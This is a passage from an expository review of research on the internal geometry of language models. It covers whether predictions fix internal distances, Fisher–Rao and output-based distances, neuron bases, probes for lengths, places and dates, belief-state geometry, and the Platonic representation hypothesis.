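The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. It shrinks towards 0 as ρ grows, while the text vectors don't move. One model has Oslo opposite Rome, and the other has Oslo opposite Berlin. Linear changes keep opposite vectors opposite, so none of them turns one arrangement into the other.

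The models differ only in probabilities too small to affect the KL divergence much. At ρ = 10, for a text about Oslo, one model gives Berlin a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and Rome about 1 in 485 million, and the other does the reverse. The natural logarithms of these two probabilities differ by 10. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if a distance based on such logarithms is small enough, the models' last-layer vectors must be similar up to a linear transformation. The guarantee is weak if the models hardly use some directions.

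Something like the swapped cities also happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers that performed about equally well, and some had substantially different last-layer vectors. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar vectors. This may affect LLMs less than classifiers, because many tokens are plausible after most texts, so more of the probabilities are large enough to matter.

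*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that for several kinds of model, including LLMs that predict the next token, the vectors in layers before the last are nearly determined up to a rigid transformation. Such transformations preserve distances, so distances between these vectors could be trusted to within some error. But a stretch that leaves every prediction unchanged, like Cain's, must either break the theorem's conditions or fit within its error, so the result is useful only for networks where that error is small.

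### Distances between predictions

One way to avoid the problem is to measure distances between a model's outputs. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, published in September, takes the probabilities that a model gives to every possible next token after prompts i and j, and defines the Fisher–Rao distance between the prompts as

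dᵢⱼ = 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢ(a) pⱼ(a)),

where the sum runs over all tokens a. If one prompt makes "yes" and "no" equally likely and another gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is about 0.894 and the distance is about 0.93.

Suppose we split "yes" into "yes" and "Yes", each with half the original probability. Nothing of substance has changed, and the Fisher–Rao distance is still 0.93, but the straight-line distance between the lists of probabilities falls from 0.57 to 0.49. Chentsov proved that, apart from the choice of unit, the Fisher–Rao way of measuring small changes is the only one unaffected by all such splits.

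These distances depend only on predictions, so changes of coordinates inside the model can't affect them. Picozzi also proves that predictions don't fix the straight-line distances between activations, for the reason Cain gives.

A further theorem concerns the *read-out subspace*, roughly the set of directions in which the tokens' log probabilities vary from text to text. Picozzi proves that a model with the wrong subspace must predict worse, by at least a constant c times the squared distance between the wrong subspace and the right one. The theorem makes several assumptions:

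- There are finitely many contexts, each with some minimum frequency.
- Every token has at least some minimum probability p in every context.
- A fixed number of directions describes the true log probabilities exactly, and the contexts vary in all of them.
- The model's subspace has that same number of dimensions. If it has more, the theorem shows only that it must contain the right one.

The constant c can be extremely small, because it is at most p²/64 times the smallest variance of the contexts in any of the directions. If the rarest token has a probability of one in a million, p²/64 is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so a model could predict almost perfectly with quite a different subspace. Picozzi's experiment gives more practical support. In four Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the prediction error grew almost exactly in proportion to the squared distance from the target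 subspace. The target was a 32-dimensional approximation to a larger Pythia model, so the result applies to that approximation and not to everything an LLM predicts.

In another experiment, Picozzi trained three types of network on eight pairs of artificial languages. Each language had 64 contexts and 64 possible next tokens, and the two languages in a pair differed in which tokens followed which contexts. Switching languages changed the distances between predictions by more than 99% of the expected amount, while switching network types hardly changed them. Most of this follows from the requirement that every network predict its language accurately, because a network that gives nearly the right probabilities must have nearly the right distances between its predictions.

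The Fisher–Rao distance is a seriously limited measure of meaning because it can be small between prompts that ask different things. For example, an LLM may continue both "The capital of Poland is" and "Poland's largest city is" with "Warsaw", which makes the distance between them almost zero. Picozzi compared distances averaged over several LLMs with those from a separate sentence-embedding model. For factual prompts, the rank correlation was 0.44, and it fell to 0.23 after controlling for similarities in wording. Distances between predictions seem to capture some differences in meaning but miss many others.

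### Measuring a step inside the model by its effect

Behaviour can also supply a way to measure small steps between activations. Picozzi gives each step δh a length based on how much it changes the output:

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh.

The matrix G depends on how the rest of the network turns activations into probabilities. If we stretch the layer and adjust the later weights to compensate, G changes so that the length stays the same. Across 99 measurements in 11 models, the actual change in output was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted change, with a median ratio of 1.000.

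The approximation gets worse for larger steps. It also gives zero length to any step that doesn't affect the next token. If an LLM's activations encode a city's latitude but nothing later uses it, changing the encoded latitude from Oslo's to Cairo's has zero length. This measure is suitable for studying what the model does, but not for recovering latitude.

Ordinary cosines may also be more orderly than the freedom to choose coordinates suggests, because training doesn't choose them at random. Cowley, Lau and colleagues compared 18 words for states of water with temperatures in Celsius inside the LLM Gemma 2 (*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, 2026). They took steps between water words, such as icy water to boiling water, and the corresponding steps between temperatures, such as 1 °C to 100 °C. They then checked whether steps that were alike among the water words were also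 alike among the temperatures. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels.

Cowley and colleagues used only the order of the cosine distances, so uneven spacing couldn't affect the result. A change of coordinates still could affect it, because it can change which of two distances is larger. Their finding therefore shows that this model's actual coordinates are orderly, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions require them to be.

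### Why neurons may be an exception

Researchers may not have to choose coordinates if they can read individual neurons. An LLM's feedforward parts contain many *neurons*, each of which computes one number from the incoming activations. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), each neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the running activations.

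Mixing neurons generally changes what a model computes, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with 0. If two neurons receive 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first changes the inputs to 0 and about −1.41, so both outputs are 0 and no later step can recover the 1. The architecture therefore distinguishes the neurons' axes from other axes. But the model's predictions don't determine its set of neurons, since replacing a neuron with two copies that each contribute half as much leaves the output exactly the same.

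An axis can be special without being meaningful. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of space, an idea called superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that they had misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

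*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the token "John" for two seemingly unrelated prompts, a question about who wrote a certain Gospel and a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When Shone and Dunlap moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which suggests that the layers share coordinates.

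Other work partly supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features extracted by a separate trained network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token in one Qwen model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%.

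That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same error fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons could still be meaningful, but a researcher would have to read more of them to follow what a large model is doing.

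Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the model's behavior wouldn't fix the distances between lists of neuron activations. In many current LLMs, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which is a plain weighted sum of the inputs. Doubling the weights in that sum doubles the activation, but halving the vector that the neuron adds leaves the output unchanged. Distances can therefore change while the output stays the same, just as doubling one coordinate in the film example took the cosine from 0 to 0.6. The neuron's total contribution, its activation times its vector, isn't affected, so it is a better reading than the activation alone.

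Neurons can serve as detectors without extra training. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons chosen for the purpose generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An LLM may have no single neuron that tracks how worried a letter sounds, and combining several neurons would again require the researcher to choose weights.

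### A test for distances

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) splits a model into a representation, which turns inputs into vectors, and a head, which turns vectors into predictions. It states that the predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when the property is the same in every admissible pair of representation and head that makes those predictions.

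A researcher can look for violations in a trained model:

1. Record the distances of interest at one layer.
2. Multiply that layer's vectors by a random invertible matrix and correct the later steps to undo the change.
3. Check that every prediction is the same, apart from rounding.
4. Measure the distances again, and repeat with other matrices.

If the distances change, they depend on the choice of coordinates. If they stay the same, they could still change under a transformation the researcher didn't try, so a proof is better where one is available. The result also depends on which transformations are allowed. Rotations preserve cosines but stretching can change them, so the researcher should say which transformations are allowed and why, for example because the architecture or the training objective rules out the rest.

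How much a failure matters depends on what one requires of a measurement. Someone who asks only that readings preserve known relations can still use cosines from one particular model, provided the cosines track known distances on new cases. They can be calibrated like a thermometer with an arbitrary scale, but the calibration may not carry over to another model, even one with identical predictions. Someone who requires that rival explanations of a score be ruled out can also use cosines, and would vary the coordinates as part of checking that the score is stable. Stine and Deitrick can treat coordinates as part of the representation, which the researcher has to choose and justify, like the distance measure.

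If a model's behavior doesn't fix its internal distances, the problem is bigger for those who rely on agreement between instruments, because two models with identical next-token predictions could differ in which letters their internal distances show as similar. Those who require the model to use a structure need more than a matching set of cosines, since the output depends on the vectors and the later weights together. They have more reason to accept distances measured by their effect on the output.

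To measure worry in letters, a researcher could add the words "The writer of this letter feels" to the end of each letter and compare the probabilities that an LLM gives to the next token. The distance between two letters would then depend only on the model's predictions for that prompt, so a different wording could change it. Readers would still have to judge whether letters that are close together sound equally worried.

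## How closely text models' internal geometry follows known quantities

We know the true distances between lengths, dates and places on a map, so researchers can check, without relying on readers' judgments, whether distances inside a text model follow them. Results range from poor to nearly perfect. Much of the difference depends on whether a study used the *native distance*, computed from whole, unaltered vectors, or fitted a formula to test whether the quantity is *recoverable* from the vectors.

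### Written measurements

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 text-embedding models on phrases such as "5 meters", which gave lengths, masses, volumes and times in metres, kilograms, litres and seconds. The numbers came from several ranges, including 0 to 10, −100 to 100 and up to 100,000. For each phrase, the researchers ranked the other phrases by their cosine similarity to it and compared this ranking with the true one.

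They scored the comparison with Kendall's tau. To compute it for n items, one takes every pair of items and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose the anchor is 2 metres and a model ranks 4 metres as closest to it, then 2.5, then 7. Of the three pairs, only 4 and 2.5 are in the wrong order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

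The real models' average τ, multiplied by 100, was 35.8, which corresponds to putting about 68% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. The best model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 50.3 and the worst scored 25.4. Size made little difference. The versions of Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 38.4, 39.5 and 37.2.

Opitz and Michail looked more closely at two popular models, all-mpnet-base-v2 and the smallest Qwen3-Embedding. Both placed 2.5 metres nearer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, and the same was true of kilograms, litres and seconds. Equal quantities in different units, such as "1 meter" and "100 centimeters", should have a similarity close to 1, but the best case, seconds and milliseconds in the Qwen model, reached only about 0.9.

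The choice of scale could explain some of the low scores. By difference, 100 metres is closer to 10 metres than to 300, but by ratio it is closer to 300. A model whose distances followed ratios would therefore lose points in a test based on differences. The choice of scale can't explain the case of 2.5 metres, though, which is closer to 3 than to 7.5 on either scale.

### Value or spelling?

The numbers 2.5 and 7.5 look alike, so Opitz and Michail suspected that the models were responding to spelling. They took 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000, and compared each model's similarities with how close the numbers were in value and in spelling. For spelling they used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It is 1 between 100 and 200, but 3 between 199 and 200. They computed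 it both on characters and on each model's tokens.

In 19 of the 24 models, at least one of these spelling measures matched the similarities better than value did. The gap varied greatly. In embeddinggemma-300m, τ was 51.6 for spelling and 3.3 for value, while in all-mpnet-base-v2 it was 27.7 for characters and 26.1 for value.

LLMs show a milder form of the same confusion when they answer in words. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six LLMs to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Closeness in value, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings on average. Spelling alone accounted for 21%, and the two together for 73%. Telling the models to treat the inputs as integers reduced spelling's share to about 16%. Measuring closeness by plain difference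 instead of logarithms lowered the combined figure from 73% to 57%, another reason not to assume that plain difference is the only sensible standard.

Embedding models still have trouble with numbers in full sentences. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models place the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" closer to a sentence about a 20% stake than to one about a 5% stake. Thirteen models averaged 54% accuracy, with those built from LLMs at 56% and older kinds at 51%. However, the test requires more than preserving the order of numbers. Stakes of 14% and 16% are equally far from 15%, so even a model that represented numerical distances perfectly could fail to place the question closer to the 16% stake.

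### Is the quantity missing, or only hard to see?

An embedding could encode a length and still give misleading distances if other features affect those distances more. To test for this, Opitz and Michail fitted a linear regression that predicted physical distance from the absolute difference between two embeddings in each coordinate, so that coordinates that followed the quantity could get more weight. On held-out data, the average τ rose only from 33.4 to 36.4. One model gained 12.3 points, but five did worse. The researchers concluded that badly calibrated similarity doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

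Their result rules out less than it may seem to. Suppose a model represents a length q and a style feature s, which is 10 for numbers with a decimal point and 0 for others. Instead of giving each its own coordinate, it stores their sum and their difference:

| Phrase | q | s | q + s | q − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.0 metres | 3 | 10 | 13 | −7 |
| 13 metres | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

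In each coordinate, "3 metres" has an absolute difference of 10 from both "3.0 metres" and "13 metres". Any distance formula that uses only the absolute differences must therefore place both phrases equally far from "3 metres", although only "3.0 metres" describes the same length. A probe for length would still be exactly right, because half the sum of the coordinates gives 3 for "3 metres" and "3.0 metres", and 13 for "13 metres".

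The regression shows that reweighting the coordinates helps little. The embeddings may still encode the quantity, and testing this would require training a probe to predict it from one embedding at a time.

### Colour words

Earlier studies seemed to show that a probe could recover colour well from a model's representations, but that the native distances between those representations followed it poorly. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with positions in CIELAB. CIELAB is a three-dimensional colour space in which distances correspond to the differences people see.

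They first compared the similarities among the models' own representations of 18 common colour words with the similarities among the colours, using the kind of check Shepard and Chipman had applied to the shapes of US states. When the words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached a rank correlation (τ) of 0.23 to 0.26. These correlations were above chance, but fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, also reached 0.23.

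They then fitted a linear map from embeddings to CIELAB colour coordinates, using 330 colour chips that 51 people had each named. Each chip's embedding was the average of the embeddings of the names it received. On held-out chips, BERT's map explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation than a control with shuffled colours.

The second result is much weaker evidence than it appears, because much of the information came from the people who named the chips. If the vectors for the 18 words are linearly independent, a linear map can send each word to any colour. When 40 people call a held-out chip "green" and 11 "blue", the map places it between the colours it has learned for those words. It could do this even if the words' vectors were random. The control doesn't detect this problem, since shuffling the colours also breaks the link between chips and names. Maps based on simple counts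 of which words occur together scored 0.70 to 0.72, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would hold out every chip with a certain name and check where the map puts that colour. Until someone runs that test, the weak match in native distances is the better evidence that these models learned something about colour.

### Places and dates

The best-known positive result is about geography and history. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave names of places, people and works to Llama-2, a family of LLMs that Meta had already trained. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes. These are the shares of variation (R²) that the probes explained for names they hadn't seen:

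| Quantity | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

To check whether the probes had merely learned each country's position, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from the probes' training data. The probes still placed these countries in roughly the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents position in its own coordinates and that the probes memorise how to convert these into latitude and longitude.

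Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment and obtained almost the same scores for Llama-2 7B, but showed that a high score doesn't require locating places within their countries. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the probes achieved. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's readings and the true values was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death was 0.12.

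Barenholtz also fitted probes to static word vectors, representing each name only by the average of its words' vectors. These probes explained about half the variation in position and in year of death. Probes on static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, explained 79% of the variation in position. For the same places, probes on Llama-2 7B explained about 90%, and their median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the static vectors. When Barenholtz withheld a whole continent, however, every probe did worse than always guessing that continent's average position.

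A probe can also recover less than the activations contain. Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything that linearly predicted a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Correlations within countries were higher than with the first probe, reaching 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe had been fitted to places across the whole world, where predicting the right country reduces error far more than locating a town correctly within it.

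Embedding models can order places too, with almost no fitting. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) took a few pairs of extreme examples, such as a place far to the north and one far to the south, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and added up the differences to get a direction. They then ranked other examples by the cosine between each one's embedding and this direction. With two pairs, one of Google's embedding models ordered well-known places with a τ of 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude. With three pairs of speeches, another company's model ordered US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 by date with a τ of 0.79.

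Two pairs are too few to teach a method the positions of many countries, so most of this order must come from the embeddings. The order may reflect something other than place or time itself. The method put the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because "statue" and "liberty" are common words or because the statue has many replicas. A direction built from one period's news could order dates within that period but not reliably outside it. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the direction follows changes in what people write about, not an abstract timeline.

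### Why dates lie along a curve

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation of where such order comes from. Writers mention 1914 with 1918 more often than with 1810. Suppose that how often two years occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the gap Δ between them. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce this co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues found that for years it falls off roughly as e^(−Δ/σ), where σ sets how quickly. If the dot products follow this formula exactly, every vector has length 1 and the distance between two years is

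‖u − v‖ = √(2 − 2e^(−Δ/σ)).

| Gap between years | σ | 2σ | 4σ | 8σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between vectors | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

A longer gap between two years always gives a larger distance, so the distances rank the gaps correctly. But a gap eight times as long gives a distance only about 1.26 times as large, and beyond a certain point all years look almost equally far apart. A little noise could then reverse the ranking.

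The years lie along a curve that keeps bending into new dimensions, which is why straight-line distances stop growing. A linear probe can still recover the year by combining several of these dimensions. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's error shrinks as it uses more dimensions, and they find the predicted rate in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The year can therefore be recovered almost exactly, even though straight-line distances badly distort the spacing between years.

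The same reasoning predicts a circle for the months, because December is as close to January as to November. Karkada and colleagues found the circle in word embeddings and in an LLM's activations. The circle remained in the word embeddings even when they removed all data about which months occur together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and how often a month occurs with them is enough to place it on the circle.

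### Beliefs about a hidden process

When a model is trained on natural text, researchers can only estimate the statistics that shape it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues instead trained small transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, on sequences from processes whose rules they knew.

One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step it emits the letter A, B or C, and the network receives only these letters. The process stays in the same state 90% of the time. State 1 emits A about 77% of the time, and state 2 emits B and state 3 emits C at the same rate.

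An observer who knows these rules, but also sees only the letters, can work out how probable each state is. Write these three probabilities as a row η. For each letter x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The table for A is:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
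| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

After seeing x, the observer updates the probabilities by

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Starting from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the letter A gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the result is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and state 2 is now the most likely.

Each such *belief state* consists of three numbers that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this for all sequences of letters produces a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller copies of itself. One can predict this shape from the rules of the process, without looking at any network.

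Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter and recorded its 64 last-layer activations, a, for every sequence. They fitted a linear map from these activations to belief states, b ≈ Wa + c. A map fitted on 20% of the data produced the fractal in the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the fitted map sent every activation vector to the centre of the triangle.

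Mess3 alone doesn't show that the network represents more than its prediction of the next letter. In this process, the probability that the next letter is A is about 0.114 + 0.659η₁, where η₁ is the probability of state 1. The same holds for the other letters and states, so anyone with the right predictions can calculate the belief state.

A second process distinguishes belief states from next-bit predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. An observer who knows where a group starts makes the same prediction for the second bit whether the first was 0 or 1. But the first bit still affects the third. If the second bit is 1, the third must be 1 after a first bit of 0, and 0 after a first bit of 1. Shai and colleagues recovered belief states from the network, and the distances between them matched the true distances with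 an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. They had to combine activations from all the layers, because no single layer was enough.

### What optimal prediction requires

To predict as well as possible, a model must at some point distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, must keep all such distinctions in that summary. They are more cautious about transformers, which can access the earlier tokens and so could in principle compute a distinction only when it is needed.

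This argument doesn't require particular distances, because changing the later weights can compensate for stretching the activations. A network doesn't even have to make the belief states linearly recoverable. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly, although no linear map recovers the belief states from its activations. Training happened to produce the linear arrangement, so a researcher can't assume that a new model has it just because the model predicts well.

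The fitted map W also means that these experiments test only whether belief states can be recovered from the activations. W picks out a few directions in activation space, and distances between the original activations may depend mostly on the other directions. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states, and they note that belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a model's activations have.

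### When one direction isn't enough

In February 2026, Sarfati and colleagues moved from these small networks towards LLMs with an experiment on Llama 3.2. For lists of normally distributed numbers, the model's activations for different means lay along a curve, although linear probes could identify the mean. The researchers trained one probe to distinguish lists with a mean of 300 from those with a mean of 350, then tested it on other neighbouring pairs. It worked for nearby means but got worse further along the curve, so no single direction represented a larger mean throughout. They needed a separate probe for each mean, with directions that changed gradually.

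This matters when someone wants to change the mean as well as read it. Besides moving the activations in a straight line or along the curve, Sarfati and colleagues tried two paths based on probes. All four started from lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100:

| Path of the activations | Effect on the model's output |
|---|---|
| Straight towards the average activations for a mean of 700 | Far too much spread by the time the mean reached 500 |
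| Along the curve of average activations | Spread much closer to 100 |
| Straight along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 | Output moved away from the intended distributions |
| Along a path built from the whole family of probes | Spread roughly right for means from 300 to 500 |

The direction that best separates two sets of activations can differ from the direction in which one set changes into the other, so an accurate probe can be a poor guide to how the model arranges the quantity. The curves are also an incomplete description. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for new combinations of mean and spread by adding the effect of each, but the predictions were inaccurate.

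In another test, the mean changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's output soon settled near 700, but its spread widened and took about 300 more tokens to recover. An observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would average all the numbers and, after seeing 300 from the new distribution, would still expect a mean of about 392. The model clearly doesn't update that way. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt faster, so the model's behavior isn't necessarily a mistake.

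### How all these findings can be true

Opitz and Michail's low scores are compatible with the high ones for places and dates, partly because the two sets of scores were measured differently. Cosine similarity uses every coordinate, including those that respond to spelling, whereas a probe can ignore most coordinates. Llama-2's native distances between cities might therefore follow geography no better than the embedding models' distances follow lengths, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes wouldn't show this.

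The models also differed. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, and Opitz and Michail suspect that this does little to encourage a model to arrange quantities by size. Training an LLM to continue sentences such as "a 3-metre rope is longer than" does more to encourage it to represent size in some form. But Feuerstein and colleagues recovered the order of places from embedding models, so training for similarity doesn't remove every quantity.

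The subject of the texts may matter as much. Places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours, and people write about them in similar words. The phrases "2.5 metres", "3 metres" and "7.5 metres" can all appear in almost any kind of text, so nothing comparable connects the first more closely with the second than with the third. Karkada and colleagues' explanation applies only to quantities where values that are close in the world also appear in similar text.

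A single experiment could separate these explanations by varying the model, the reading method and the kind of text. Qwen3-Embedding is built from the Qwen3 LLMs, so a researcher could give city names and written lengths to both an embedding model and the LLM it came from. For each model and kind of text, the researcher would compute τ from native distances, then train a probe to read the quantity itself and compute τ again from the differences between the probe's readings on new cases.

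| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Native distances fail for lengths in both models, but the probe succeeds in both | Other features swamp a quantity that is still there |
| The probe recovers length from the LLM but not from the embedding model | Training for similarity removed the quantity |
| Both readings work for cities and fail for lengths, in both models | Ordinary text doesn't teach a model to arrange written lengths by size |

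The probe for length would need a special control, because the value of a written number is a weighted sum of its digits. For example, 482 is 100 × 4 + 10 × 8 + 2. A linear probe could compute this sum from activations that record only which digit is in which place, so its success might show only that the activations preserve how the number is written. The researcher should train the probe on lengths in metres and test it on lengths in kilometres or written out in words. A probe that had learned only the weighted sum would rank "0.5 kilometres" as shorter than "3 metres".

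## Whether agreement between models shows that they track the world

Researchers have no reference like a map for checking a model's distances when measuring the worry in letters or the novelty of papers, so they may compare models with one another instead. If separately trained models arrive at similar internal geometry, they may all have picked up the structure of what the texts are about. But they may also have learned from similar texts by similar methods, in which case they would share mistakes too.

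### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of input. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The photographs and sentences used to train the networks correspond to those shadows.

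Huh and colleagues' best-known evidence compares LLMs with vision models, which turn images into vectors. They gave Wikipedia images to the vision models and their captions to the LLMs. For each image and its caption, they checked what share of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The better an LLM was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the vision models. However, the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

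They explain the trend by a shared cause, and they prove that this explanation works in an idealised world:

1. The world is a series of events, some of which occur close together more often than chance would predict.
2. Every event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either.
3. Two images therefore occur close together exactly as often as the two events do, and so do the two sentences.
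4. Each model learns to tell observations that occurred close together from observations taken at random moments. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of its vectors for a and b becomes log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant.
5. These probabilities are the same for images and sentences, so the two models have the same dot products, apart from the constant, and the same distances.

For example, if rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, the logarithm is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6, whether a model learns from photographs or from text.

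Step 2 is the weakest. A caption omits most of what a photograph contains, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect that models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

They also describe three pressures towards agreement. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. These pressures would lead models to the same summary of their data even if the data were inaccurate, so the link to reality depends on the argument from shared causes.

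### Close neighbours and whole patterns

Measures of similarity between models differ in what they compare. *Local* measures compare which items are close to each other. The measure that Huh and colleagues used, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average over all items i of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of the k items nearest to i in models A and B. *Global* measures compare the whole pattern of distances. The most common is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. To compute it, one shifts each model's vectors so that their average is zero, makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of items, and takes the cosine similarity between the two models' tables.

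Suppose two models each place six cities along a line:

| City | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0 | 0 |
| Stockholm | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | 10 | 20 |
| Naples | 11 | 21 |
| Cairo | 20 | 10 |
| Alexandria | 21 | 11 |

Every city has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But model A puts the Italian cities in the middle, while model B puts the Egyptian ones there. With one number per city, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers, which is only 0.25. Matching the cities at random would give 0.2 on average for both CKA and the k = 1 overlap. At k = 2 the overlap falls to 0.5, compared with 0.4 for random matching, so even a local measure depends on how many neighbours you count.

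### How much of the agreement is chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that size alone can make models look more alike, for two reasons. First, the chance level of CKA rises with the number of directions in which the vectors vary. According to a formula in Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Plato to Aristotle*, two unrelated sets of 1,024 vectors have an average CKA of about 0.1 if each set varies equally in 100 directions, and about 0.39 if each varies equally in 400. The chance overlap of ten nearest neighbours is about 0.01 in both cases. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

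To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images, finding the best match between layers again each time. They set a threshold c at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to 0 if s was below c. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

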